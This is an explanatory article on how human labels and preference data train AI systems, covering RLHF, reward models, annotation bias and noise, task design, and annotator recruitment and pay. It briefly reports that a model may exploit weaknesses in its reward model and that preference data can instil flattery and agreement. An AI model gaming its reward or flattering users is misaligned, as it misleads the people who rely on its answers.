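# Using human feedback and collective judgement to improve AI training data and detect bias

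## What human labels are for and how they go wrong

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn from recorded human judgements. People mark scans as healthy or diseased, sort comments into abusive and harmless, score translations, or pick the better of two chatbot answers. A training program then adjusts a model until its outputs resemble these judgements. The people are called *annotators*, each thing they judge is an *item*, and each recorded judgement is a *label*. Training treats the labels as correct, so the model learns to repeat mistakes that annotators make often enough.

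Language models now do some of this work. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how they write training prompts, answer them and judge the answers, far more cheaply than people can. Developers still pay for human judgement. Anthropic reports in the documentation for its model Claude Fable 5.1 that it engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". The company's *Training Data Summary* (2026) also lists preference data, meaning records of which response people chose, as part of Claude Opus 5's training text.

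### Training a classifier

The simplest thing to build from labels is a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories. Suppose, as a running example, that a company has 1,000 chatbot replies and wants a filter that catches harmful replies before users see them. Several annotators label each reply "harmful" or "acceptable", and the company settles on one label per reply, for instance by majority vote.

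The classifier reads a reply and outputs a probability p that it is harmful. The training program compares p with the label and computes a penalty called the loss, which is −log p if the label is "harmful" and −log(1 − p) if it is "acceptable". It then changes the model's internal numbers slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over all the replies, usually several times.

Suppose the classifier gives a reply a 0.9 probability of being harmful. If the annotators labelled the reply "harmful", the loss is about 0.11. If they mistakenly labelled it "acceptable", the loss is 2.30, more than twenty times as large. A wrong label therefore has the largest effect on training when the classifier was confident and right. Scattered mistakes shift the classifier in different directions and partly cancel over a large dataset, but mistakes that follow a pattern do not. If annotators label most replies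 containing slang as harmful, the classifier will learn to treat slang as a sign of harm, even in replies no annotator ever saw.

### From comparisons to a chatbot

Building a chatbot takes more than a filter, because the language model it starts from has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, which continued a sentence about the US president in 2006 with George W. Bush's name, then went on to the governor of Florida, gambling law and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had been further trained to act as an assistant, answered in two sentences.

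OpenAI set the pattern for that further training with a family of models called InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method, which used about 40 contractors and had three steps. First, the contractors wrote example answers to prompts, and the researchers trained the language model to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. Second, the contractors ranked four to nine *candidate responses* to each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairwise comparisons, so this produced a large amount of *preference data*, which the researchers used to train a *reward model* to score responses as people would. Third, they trained the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The whole procedure is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF).

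*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), gives two reasons for asking contractors to compare answers instead of writing more of them. People often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one, and qualities such as tone, politeness or creativity have no single correct answer to imitate.

The reward model gives each response a number, r. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of an annotator choosing response A over response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

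P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. If response A scores 1 point higher than response B, annotators choose A about 73% of the time, and if it scores 3 points higher, about 95%. Training raises the probability of the choices annotators made, using the same kind of loss as a classifier. As Lambert notes, the chosen response only has to be better than the alternatives shown, and every candidate may be wrong.

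In the last step, the language model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The algorithm also subtracts a penalty from the score if the language model drifts too far from the starting model. The reward model only estimates what people want, and Liu and colleagues warn that without the penalty, the language model may exploit weaknesses in that estimate rather than improve.

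Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), showed how to train the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a reward model, by raising the probability of each chosen response relative to the rejected one. DPO uses the same human choices, so the faults in those choices affect it too.

A modest amount of human judgement can have a very large effect. Annotators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. RLHF is now one part of a longer training sequence that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. RLHF mostly handles style and preferences that are hard to write down. Annotators' weaknesses can also pass from preference data into the finished model. Lambert lists a liking for flattery and agreement, for length, for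 certain formatting, and for responses that merely open well.

### Splitting a rating into its parts

These faults differ in kind, and the remedy for one can be useless against another. Suppose that the annotators in the invented case rate each reply for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 100. One recorded rating is then a sum:

rating = value sought + shared bias + personal bias + occasion error

Three kinds of error can separate a rating from the value sought, which is the score the company wants to know. *Shared bias* pushes all the annotators in the same direction, as when everyone overrates the harm in a reply because it contains a swear word. Personal bias belongs to one annotator, who may be stricter than the rest of the pool. Occasion error varies from moment to moment and can come from a misread word, tiredness or the shock of the previous item. Personal biases average to zero over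 the whole pool by definition, because whatever the annotators have in common counts as shared bias. Occasion errors also average to zero. Personal bias and occasion error together make up the *noise* in a rating, the error that varies between annotators or occasions.

Now let n annotators rate the same reply once each, independently, and take the average. Write b for the shared bias and s for the individual spread, which is the standard deviation of the noise. The average contains b in full, because the average of n copies of b is b. The noise behaves differently. Variances of independent errors add up, so the sum of n ratings has variance n × s². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², which leaves s²/n. The expected squared error of the average is the square of the bias plus this variance, and its square root is the typical error:

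typical error = √(b² + s²/n)

With an invented shared bias of 5 points and an individual spread of 20, the formula gives:

| Annotators | Noise left in the average | Shared bias | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 5 | 20.6 |
| 4 | 10.0 | 5 | 11.2 |
| 16 | 5.0 | 5 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 5 | 5.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 5 | 5.0 |

The first three extra annotators remove nearly half the error. Going from 100 to 1,000 annotators per reply removes about a third of a point. Adding annotators averages out noise but doesn't reduce shared bias, so sixteen people with no shared bias would do as well as the thousand in the last row. A majority vote on two-way labels doesn't remove shared bias either.

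Averaging works better when the ratings come from different people. Suppose the spread of 20 combines personal biases with a standard deviation of 12 and occasion errors with a standard deviation of 16 (the squares, 144 and 256, add up to 400). If one annotator rates the same reply four times, with no memory of the earlier answers, averaging reduces only the occasion error, and the typical error is 15.3 rather than the 11.2 expected from four different annotators. The annotators also need to work independently. If they confer, or copy an answer they can see, their errors become correlated, and the common part acts like a shared bias. Even a correlation of 0.1 between each pair of annotators would keep the typical error above 8 points, however many of them the company hired.

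Agreement between annotators is evidence of how much their individual judgements vary, but it tells us almost nothing about any bias they share. In the InstructGPT project, annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also split them into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested these models on the group left out. The models predicted the choices of the annotators they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy and those of the left-out group with 69.6%. The small drop is good evidence that the annotators had a lot in common, but it doesn't show whether they shared sound judgement or a bias. Finding that out takes tests with items designed to reveal a bias.

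Asking annotators to compare responses automatically removes one kind of shared bias. If all annotators would rate every response 5 points too harshly, this doesn't affect which of two responses they choose, because the gap between the scores stays the same. But a bias tied to a feature of the response remains. Annotators who overvalue length will favour longer responses, and the reward model will learn to do the same.

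### Galton's ox

The best-known case of averaging that worked is a weight-judging competition at a livestock show in Plymouth, England, which the statistician Francis Galton described in *Vox Populi* (*Nature*, 1907). Visitors paid sixpence for a card and wrote down what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. The closest guesses won prizes. Galton threw out thirteen defective or illegible cards, which left 787. He reported a middle guess of 1,207 pounds against a true weight of 1,198, and thought the result "more creditable to the trustworthiness of a democratic judgment" than one might have expected.

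Both figures were slightly off. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to Galton's papers and found that the true weight was 1,197 pounds and the median, or middle guess, was 1,208. The mean guess was exactly right, at 1,197. The median was higher than the mean because the larger misses were on the low side.

The contest can be used to check the formula. The guesses had a standard deviation of 61.9 pounds, so a single entrant was typically off by about 5% of the animal's weight. With no shared bias, the mean of 787 independent guesses should miss by about 61.9/√787, or 2.2 pounds, so an error of zero was slightly lucky. It also suggests that any shared bias was small, because a mean this close would have been very unlikely if the whole crowd had leaned 10 pounds in one direction.

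Several features of the contest may explain why the crowd was so nearly unbiased. The entrants wrote their guesses on separate cards, and Galton stressed that no oratory had swayed them. The entry fee discouraged jokers, the prizes rewarded care, and there was one right answer, which could be checked by weighing. The entrants also included butchers and farmers. In *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, Perry-Coste (1907), a reader of *Nature*, objected that Galton had made far too little of this. He suspected that the great majority of entrants in such contests worked with cattle and judged the weight of live animals as an essential part of their business. If he was right, the contest is weak evidence for the wisdom of an arbitrary crowd. People who judge cattle for a living soon find out when they are wrong, which could plausibly explain why their errors scattered around the true weight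 instead of leaning to one side.

The company with the 1,000 replies can copy some of these conditions by having its annotators work separately, paying them properly and finding people who know the subject. But it has no objective measure of a reply's quality to check their judgements against afterwards.

### When there is no single value to find

The formula assumes that each reply has one true score, which may be false when people differ in their values. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, a companion to Lambert's textbook, describes preferences as "what we reach for when there is no right answer". Suppose one of the replies is a joke about a religion. Half the annotators rate its harmfulness at 20 and half at 80, and all of them have read it carefully and would give the same rating next week. The average is 50, a score nobody gave. With more annotators, the error calculated by the formula would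 shrink, but only because the average of 50 would be estimated more precisely. A standard reward model has the same problem. If half the annotators firmly prefer response A and half firmly prefer B, it learns equal scores for the two, just as it would if everyone were indifferent.

The average then estimates the opinion of whoever happened to be in the pool. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure fitted the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and the researchers themselves, rather than to human values in general.

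Early in the project, the researchers also had trouble with a question much like the one in the invented case. They asked contractors to mark whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because answering it required too much speculation about how somebody would eventually use the output. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the text denigrates a protected class or contains violent content. "Harmful or acceptable?" leads annotators to speculate in the same way, so some of the disagreement will come from the question rather than from the annotators.

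## Designing the labelling task

The designer of a labelling task decides how to word the rule, what kind of answer to ask for, which items to show and how to lay out the screen. Any of these choices can introduce a bias that the labellers share.

### Writing the rule

In the invented case, the company first needs to replace "Harmful or acceptable?" with questions that annotators can answer from the text in front of them. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026), a course based on survey researchers' long experience with wording questions, advises designers to avoid ambiguous terms, to put definitions on the screen instead of behind a link, and to avoid "double-barreled" questions, which ask two things at once. For example, a "yes" to "Is this reply dangerous or insulting?" wouldn't show which one the annotator meant. The company could ask separately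 whether the reply gives practical help with injuring someone and whether it insults people for belonging to a group, and count the reply as harmful if either answer is yes.

Borderline examples show annotators how to label cases that a guideline's wording leaves unclear. The company's guideline might include a crime story in which a character poisons a rival, and a reply that quotes a slur to explain why it is offensive, each with the correct label and the reason for it. Obvious examples are less useful because most annotators would label them correctly anyway.

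Vague words in a labelling task can make annotators seem to have different preferences when they are answering different questions. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each may apply their own reading consistently, so asking them again would not expose the problem.

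A good labelling rule doesn't need to remove all disagreement among annotators. Kraus and Kroll (2025) argue in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* that sound task design can reduce the noise in this disagreement while preserving the part that reflects real differences between users.

### Choosing the answer format

Each format records something different:

| Format | What it records | Cost | Response bias it invites |
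|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no label | Which side of a line the item falls on | Lowest | Annotators draw the line in different places |
| Rating scale | How strong a quality is | Low, with one item to read | Annotators favour different parts of the scale |
| Pairwise choice | Which of two items is better, but not whether either is good | Two items to read | Length, formatting and position sway the choice |
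| Ranking | The order of several items | More to read and remember | Middle positions may get less care |
| Written correction | What a better answer would look like | High, because it takes writing and often expertise | Annotators may leave faults in text they were given |
| Explanation | Why the annotator chose an answer | Writing time, plus time to read it | Stock phrases and reasons invented afterwards |

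The exact design of a rating scale seems to matter little. *Baby Bear* (2024) cites earlier research that found minimal differences in reliability and completion time between numbered scales and sliders. People's habits matter more, because annotators prefer particular intervals on a scale, as *You are an expert annotator* (2024) notes.

Comparisons avoid that problem, but comparing everything with everything is expensive. The company's 1,000 replies would make 499,500 pairs. Best–worst scaling is a cheaper kind of ranking, in which annotators see four items and pick only the two extremes. If they choose reply A as the most harmful and D as the least, A is more harmful than B, C and D, and both B and C are more harmful than D. Two clicks have settled five of the six possible comparisons, leaving only B against C. *SemRel2024* (2024), which used the method on sentence pairs in 13 languages,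 puts the number of sets needed for reliable scores at about twice the number of items. The company would need about 2,000 sets, with each reply appearing in eight. The score is:

score = (times chosen as most harmful − times chosen as least harmful) / times shown

A reply that annotators chose as the most harmful five times and the least harmful once would score (5 − 1)/8, or 0.5.

Written answers carry the most information, but designers have to work to keep them useful. The guideline for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public preference dataset, calls for a justification of 10 to 50 words and forbids vague statements. Eckman and colleagues warn that corrections are open to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion, when annotators check an answer that software has already filled in. Agreeing takes less effort than finding and typing the right answer.

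### Comparisons against ratings

Developers often assume that comparisons produce better data than ratings, on the theory that people can tell two things apart more reliably than they can score one alone. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *JudgmentBench* with 51 lawyers and 30 legal tasks. They had a language model write answers at three levels of quality and checked whether the lawyers could recover the intended order. The lawyers picked the better answer in 66.9% of direct comparisons. When they scored answers against a detailed checklist, the better answer scored higher only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%. A comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes and a checklist 4.7.

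However, the better answers were also usually longer. Yang and colleagues regenerated the weaker answer in each pair to reverse which was longer, then ran 300 more comparisons. They estimated that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over guessing was associated with length. Removing that share would cut the overall result from 66.9% to about 56%, close to the checklist figure. The lawyers may have had good reason to favour length, since careful legal work often takes more words, and the checklist scores may partly reflect length too. The experiment is strong evidence that comparisons are quicker for this kind of work, but weaker evidence that they measure quality better.

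Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, found no evidence that preference data were better than ratings. They had 33 annotators on a graduate course rate each response in 720 pairs of chatbot responses from 1 to 5 and, separately, choose the better response in each pair and say how much better it was. Agreement between annotators was 0.48 for the ratings and 0.43 for the preferences, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

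The two formats also gave different answers. Dsouza and Kovatchev converted each annotator's ratings into a preference and found that it matched the same annotator's direct choice only 60% of the time, counting "no preference" as a third option. Most pairs that caused strong disagreement in one format did not do so in the other. Some of this is probably ordinary inconsistency, since the annotators did the tasks at different times. But Ghafouri and colleagues point to older psychology experiments in which people chose A over B and still rated B higher, so the format may change what people pay attention to. Dsouza and Kovatchev measured agreement, not accuracy, and deliberately left "quality" undefined, so their study doesn't show that ratings would do as well under a precise rule.

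The speed advantage of comparisons depends on the task. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people took about ten seconds to rate a caption, and comparing captions was more reliable but not clearly faster. A designer can also combine the formats. For *SAM Audio* (2025), a model that isolates sounds in recordings, evaluators rated two outputs side by side and also stated a preference. This reduced the uncertainty about the difference between models by up to about 20% compared with rating outputs singly, but took twice as long as asking for a preference alone. It also biased the ratings, because an output was rated lower when it appeared next to a better one.

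For its filter, the company should ask about each reply separately. A comparison would show only which of two replies is worse, and both might be acceptable.

### Leaving room for "cannot say"

Annotators who have no opinion, or can't judge, will still choose an answer if the task requires one. Ghafouri and colleagues report that adding an "I don't know" option to surveys can greatly change the distribution of answers.

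Ties are common when the options are close. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examines votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models. In the median pairing of models, 11.4% of votes were ties, and the figure rose to 21.1% where the models were closely matched. Without a tie button, many of these voters would have chosen almost at random, and the data would have recorded their choices as preferences.

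An annotator who doesn't pick a winner may think the two replies are equally good, think both are unacceptable, or not know. The *HelpSteer3-Preference* guideline has a separate option for pairs in which both responses are so bad that picking a winner is pointless. The company could also let annotators choose "cannot say" for replies they have no means of checking, such as medical advice. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) cites research suggesting that an "unsure" option doesn't encourage careless answers and helps to identify ambiguous items. The company can check this in its own data. Replies that many annotators mark "cannot say" are probably hard to judge, but if one annotator chooses it everywhere, the problem is probably with that annotator.

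### Which responses people can choose from

People can only express preferences among the responses they are shown. Suppose someone who has lost a relative wants a chatbot to offer religious comfort, but all four candidate responses are secular. Their choice will show which secular response they liked best, but not that they wanted a religious one.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They surveyed 15,000 people, with a nationally representative sample of 3,000 from each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and chose between four responses to each. Three were hand-picked to differ in values, and the fourth was the default response of a Llama model. Most sets of responses varied along one of two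 dimensions from research on world values. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values. The second runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress autonomy and tolerance.

Within every country, people's choices were spread widely along both dimensions. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts and used another model to classify the values in their responses. Nearly all the English responses leaned towards the secular-rational and self-expression ends. They matched only 41% of human preferences, where a match means that a person's scores were at least as high as the lowest model score on both dimensions.

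The 41% comes from the main analysis, which leaves out every case in which someone chose the default Llama response (61% of choices in the United States and 35% in India). Zhang and colleagues excluded these choices because the default usually leaned the same way as one of the hand-picked responses, which gave that side two chances of being chosen. When they put these choices back in, people's scores shifted towards self-expression but stayed balanced between traditional and secular-rational values. The 41% therefore describes the range of values the models expressed, not the share of people who are happy with a chatbot's answers.

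Candidate responses are usually sampled independently, with some randomness in the choice of words. Sets of four sampled this way included at least one response with traditional values only 15% of the time, and at least one with survival values 30% of the time. Adding more randomness didn't reliably increase this coverage. Zhang and colleagues instead prompted a single model to write all four responses together, telling it to "generate four responses that represent diverse values". Coverage rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values. They call this method negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely.

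In one test by Zhang and colleagues, the choice of candidate responses had a large effect on training. They had a model judge consistently pick the more traditional response, and used DPO to teach that preference to a small Llama model. When the candidates came independently from 21 models, the trained model gave the more traditional response in 56% of comparisons with the original, where 50% would mean no change. When the candidates were deliberately varied responses from one model, it did so in 81%. The test measured how well a model could be trained on a preference using each set of candidates, but it didn't measure what people want, because a model judge supplied the preferences.

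The researchers used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are not in English. Annotators explained their choices in writing for 44% of the comparisons, which may help show when none of the candidates suited them. The method still depends on one model's version of "diverse values", and candidates that differ in values can share the same factual mistake.

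### Order, layout and appearance

Even with the same items and the same definitions, the screen can change the labels. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, randomly assigned 917 annotators to five versions of a task on the same 3,000 tweets. All versions asked whether a tweet contained offensive language and whether it contained hate speech:

| Layout | Offensive | Hate speech |
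|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The single-screen layout produced the fewest positive labels of both kinds. Kern and colleagues suspect that it is also the most common layout in practice, because it needs the fewest clicks. Models trained on its labels were slightly worse at detecting offensive language, with 77% accuracy compared with 79–80% for the others. No layout is known to give the correct percentages, so the company should at least record which one it used.

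The items an annotator has just seen can also affect a judgement. One annotator for the *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reported giving a text a lower subjectivity score after several highly subjective ones in a row. The order of responses within a comparison can matter too. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly presented two responses one after the other and found that people rated the second slightly higher. In the data behind *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), by contrast, people chose the second response almost exactly half the time. Randomising the order is an easy precaution in either case, because it turns a shared bias into noise, even if annotators still favour the second response.

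Randomising can't remove a preference for length or formatting, because these stay with the response wherever it appears. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website for comparing chatbots, warns that longer, more confident or emoji-filled answers may win votes, and that some visitors may not read both answers carefully. Evidence on formatting alone is more limited. In a small check for *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people preferred the version with headings, bullets and bold text in 57% of 60 verdicts, a difference that could be due to chance. Whether people read or hear the responses can matter more than these effects. Broukhim and colleagues had one group read pairs of responses and another hear them, and the two groups favoured the same response in only 53 of 100 pairs.

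### Running a pilot

A pilot is a small trial in which several annotators label the same items before the main work begins. The designer looks for signs of a fault, changes the task and tries again. For the company, the signs might be:

| What the pilot data show | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| Annotators split on one type of reply and give different reasons | A vague term in the rule |
| Annotators rank replies alike, but their average ratings differ | Different use of the scale |
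| Answers on specialist topics are close to 50:50 | No "cannot say" option |
| Explanations mention only wording, or ask for something no candidate offers | Candidates that are too alike |
| The share of "harmful" labels changes when the questions swap places | An order effect |
| A response loses its lead when an editor trims it without changing its content | A preference for length |
| Agreement falls towards the end of a session | Fatigue |

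Revising the labelling rule can greatly improve agreement between annotators. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), annotators looked for arguments with unstated parts. Their agreement rose from 0.018, barely above chance, to 0.454 by the third set, and it rose most sharply after the researchers narrowed the rule to controversial content. In a pilot for *Annotating Errors in English Learners' Written Language Production* (2025), two annotators discussed their disagreements after each batch. Their agreement on which words to highlight rose markedly after a major rewrite of that part of the guideline. *Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus* (2026) suggests that two rounds are usually enough.

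People who revise a rule together may come to agree because they remember their discussions, so it is worth testing the revised rule on people who did not take part. In *LazyReview A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews* (2025), agreement rose from 0.31 to 0.38 and then to 0.52 over three rounds, the last of which added worked examples. A new group labelling the same items reached 0.32, 0.36 and 0.48. This is good evidence that the written guideline worked without the original discussions, but weaker evidence that the examples caused the final rise, because the third round used new items that may have been easier.

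A bad rule can also raise agreement. If the company told annotators to label every reply containing a swear word as harmful, they would agree almost perfectly, but the filter would learn to block harmless jokes that contain swear words.

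## Choosing, paying and checking the annotators

### Whom to ask

The company's two questions, about practical help with injuring someone and about insults to groups, call for different annotators. Whether a poison recipe would work is a factual question that few people can answer, so the company needs a toxicologist. To judge whether a joke insults Muslims, on which a toxicologist has no special insight, the company should ask Muslims, who know how people use such jokes against them. It should also ask a representative sample of the public if it wants the filter to follow general standards. To find out whether users are satisfied with the chatbot, it should ask them.

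All of these groups miss things. Experts make mistakes and may share the assumptions of their profession. In a representative sample, the majority can outvote small groups. Eckman and colleagues give the example of a straight majority that rates anti-gay tweets as safe. Members of a targeted group notice insults that others overlook, but they don't all agree, and most people may not share their view. Users know whether they liked an answer, but often can't tell whether its medical advice was right.

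Choosing experts rather than the public can change a large share of the labels. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 Americans of varied ages and ethnicities each rate the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. A safety expert also labelled every conversation, and five more experts checked the labels. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority in 34% of conversations. The expert chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" in 30%, and the reverse happened in 4%. The figures don't show whether the experts spotted dangers that the crowd missed or applied a stricter policy, which is possible because they also write the guidelines for raters.

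A representative sample is hard to get online. Eckman and colleagues describe crowdworkers as younger and more educated than the general population, with lower incomes. These differences bias the labels only if they also affect the workers' answers. Survey researchers correct an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to people from underrepresented groups. If a population is half group A and half group B, but a reply has nine labels from A and three from B, the company can count each B label three times. Weighting adds noise, however, and those 12 weighted labels are only about as precise as nine unweighted ones. Weighting also can't correct for traits nobody measured. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, found that a sample from Prolific, a recruitment platform, closely matched census figures for age and sex but still differed substantially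 from a nationally representative sample in its attitudes to AI.

### What backgrounds and attitudes explain

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 Americans to rate 15 short posts for offensiveness and answer questions about their beliefs. Five of the posts expressed prejudice against Black people. White annotators rated these only slightly less offensive than Black annotators did, averaging 3.59 out of 5 compared with 3.85. Attitudes predicted the ratings much better than race did. The more strongly annotators endorsed racist beliefs on a questionnaire, the less offensive they found the posts, with a correlation of −0.51. The questionnaire therefore accounted for about a quarter of the variation between annotators. The share would probably be lower for single labels, because averaging each person's ratings over five posts removed some of the noise.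 More conservative annotators also tended to rate posts in African American English as more toxic.

Newer research has found that annotators' demographic traits usually explain little of the variation in their labels. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, examined three datasets, including DICES. Among people judging the same item, no single trait accounted for more than 6.2% of the variation in labels, and in DICES the maximum was 1.7%. Two annotators from the same demographic group were at most 3.1 percentage points more likely to agree than two from different groups.

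Effects as small as these on individual labels can still change the majority label. Suppose that 40% of group A and 60% of group B would label one of the company's replies "harmful". If the groups are equally large, group membership explains only 4% of the variation, because people within each group disagree so much. Two people from the same group would agree 52% of the time, and two from different groups 48%. But the majority of a panel of 101 people from group A would vote "acceptable" about 98% of the time, and the majority of a same-sized panel from group B would vote "harmful" equally often. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used language models to predict labels. Telling a model about an annotator's background hardly helped it predict that person's label, but made its estimates of the average label more accurate.

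A trait may also matter only for certain items. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) analysed more than 205,000 labels from four datasets of harmful language. Their statistical model accounted for how strict each annotator was, so that a few strict older people, for example, would not look like an effect of age. In two of the datasets, no trait or attitude clearly predicted the labels on its own, but combinations of traits and wording did. In one dataset, hateful words raised the ratings of older annotators more than those of younger ones. However, when the researchers split another dataset's annotators into two similar halves, only about half of the effects appeared in both. Their method also shrinks small, uncertain effects towards zero, so an effect it doesn't find may still exist.

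Maurer and colleagues suggest having many women from different backgrounds label slurs aimed at women. Munir (2026), in *Reclaiming the Loop*, argues more generally for matching annotators' identities to the content they judge. The company could send jokes about a religion to believers as well as to its general pool, and let anyone label replies about the weather. It should record which panel gave which label, because a model trained on one group's ratings will learn that group's standards.

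### Pay and working conditions

Annotation ranges from piecework to professional consulting. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) describes a Venezuelan woman in Colombia who earned between 5 and 25 US cents per task. Outlier, a subsidiary of the labelling company Scale AI, was at the time advertising $30 to $50 an hour for experts in subjects such as biology. The professional end of the market is now large. Mercor, a start-up that sells training data, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports rates of $150 an hour or more for people such as lawyers, programmers and investment bankers, but describes even their work as precarious.

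Many workers in rich countries earn much less. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Communications Workers of America (a trade union) and a campaign group, covers 160 data workers in the United States. Their median wage was $15 an hour. More than half of those who had a time estimate for each task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. Eighty-seven percent said they regularly got tasks without adequate training. The report also lists unclear evaluation metrics as a problem.

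Rushed and poorly trained annotators may plausibly fall back on easy cues, such as a swear word or the length of an answer, which would add shared bias as well as noise. This is an inference, because the survey recorded what workers said about their conditions and did not compare labels produced under different conditions. A direct test would vary the pay and measure the result. One planned and registered trial, *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, would do this with about 4,000 online participants to see what leads them to use AI.

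There is better evidence that the choice of platform matters. Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, recruited 5,200 survey respondents through 10 platforms. Platforms with their own participant panels supplied better data than marketplaces that combine many suppliers. The platforms with their own panels charged more, but cost less per response of acceptable quality. The platforms differed in much more than pay, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of pay. Gordon works for Prolific, as Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* notes, and Prolific competes in this market.

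### Tests and check items

Eckman and colleagues recommend that annotators pass a test on items with known answers before they start. *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data* (Celebi, Exley and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar approach for surveys, in which researchers recruit widely for a first study and then invite back only the people who gave good data. Researchers can continue testing annotators during the work with *check items*, which also have known answers but look like ordinary items.

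Some good annotators will fail a short test, and some poor ones will pass. Suppose the company uses ten check items and requires eight correct answers. An annotator who is right 90% of the time will fail about 7% of the time, and someone who guesses at random will pass about 5% of the time. With 20 check items and a pass mark of 16, these figures fall to about 4% and 0.6%.

These calculations assume that the official answers are correct. If the company used expert labels like those in DICES, an annotator who always sided with the crowd's majority would score about 66% and fail. People with a reasonable minority reading are at even greater risk. Suppose four of the 20 check items are jokes about religion that the company considers acceptable, and a devout annotator finds all four insulting. To pass, this annotator has to get all of the other 16 right, which would happen only about 19% of the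 time at 90% accuracy. If the company then removed everyone who failed, the remaining annotators would agree more, and the labels would look more reliable.

The company should use check items only where the written rule settles the answer, as it does for a reply that gives detailed instructions for making a poison. Before removing annotators who fail these items, it should ask them to explain their answers.

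Speed can also help identify unreliable raters. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of their 123 raters, for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The median time was two minutes per conversation, and they counted how often each rater took less than a half, a third or a quarter of that. A pattern of very fast answers is more informative than one or two, since some conversations are easy. But they say more work is needed to tell sincere disagreement from rater error.

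### Annotators who use AI

An annotator can also paste the question into a chatbot and submit its answer. The best recent measurements come from surveys rather than labelling projects, though they cover platforms that also supply annotators. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, gave a five-minute survey to about 50 people on each of two platforms in July and August 2025. They flagged anyone who did one of three things:

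- copied text from the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere
- pasted as many times as there were open-ended questions
- admitted to using AI.

This caught 8% of people on Prolific and 83.7% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older platform for small online tasks. The samples were small, and Xu and Malkin had no way to confirm who had used AI, but chance could not plausibly explain such a large gap.

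Some participants may be software agents that complete the whole task. Gordon and colleagues detected agents in 11–16% of cases on Mechanical Turk and in 1% or fewer on every other platform, and most looked more like traditional bots than language models. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports that between 6% and 41% of participants on seven platforms failed its AI tests, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. The two studies used different tests, so the overall rate is uncertain, but both found large differences between platforms.

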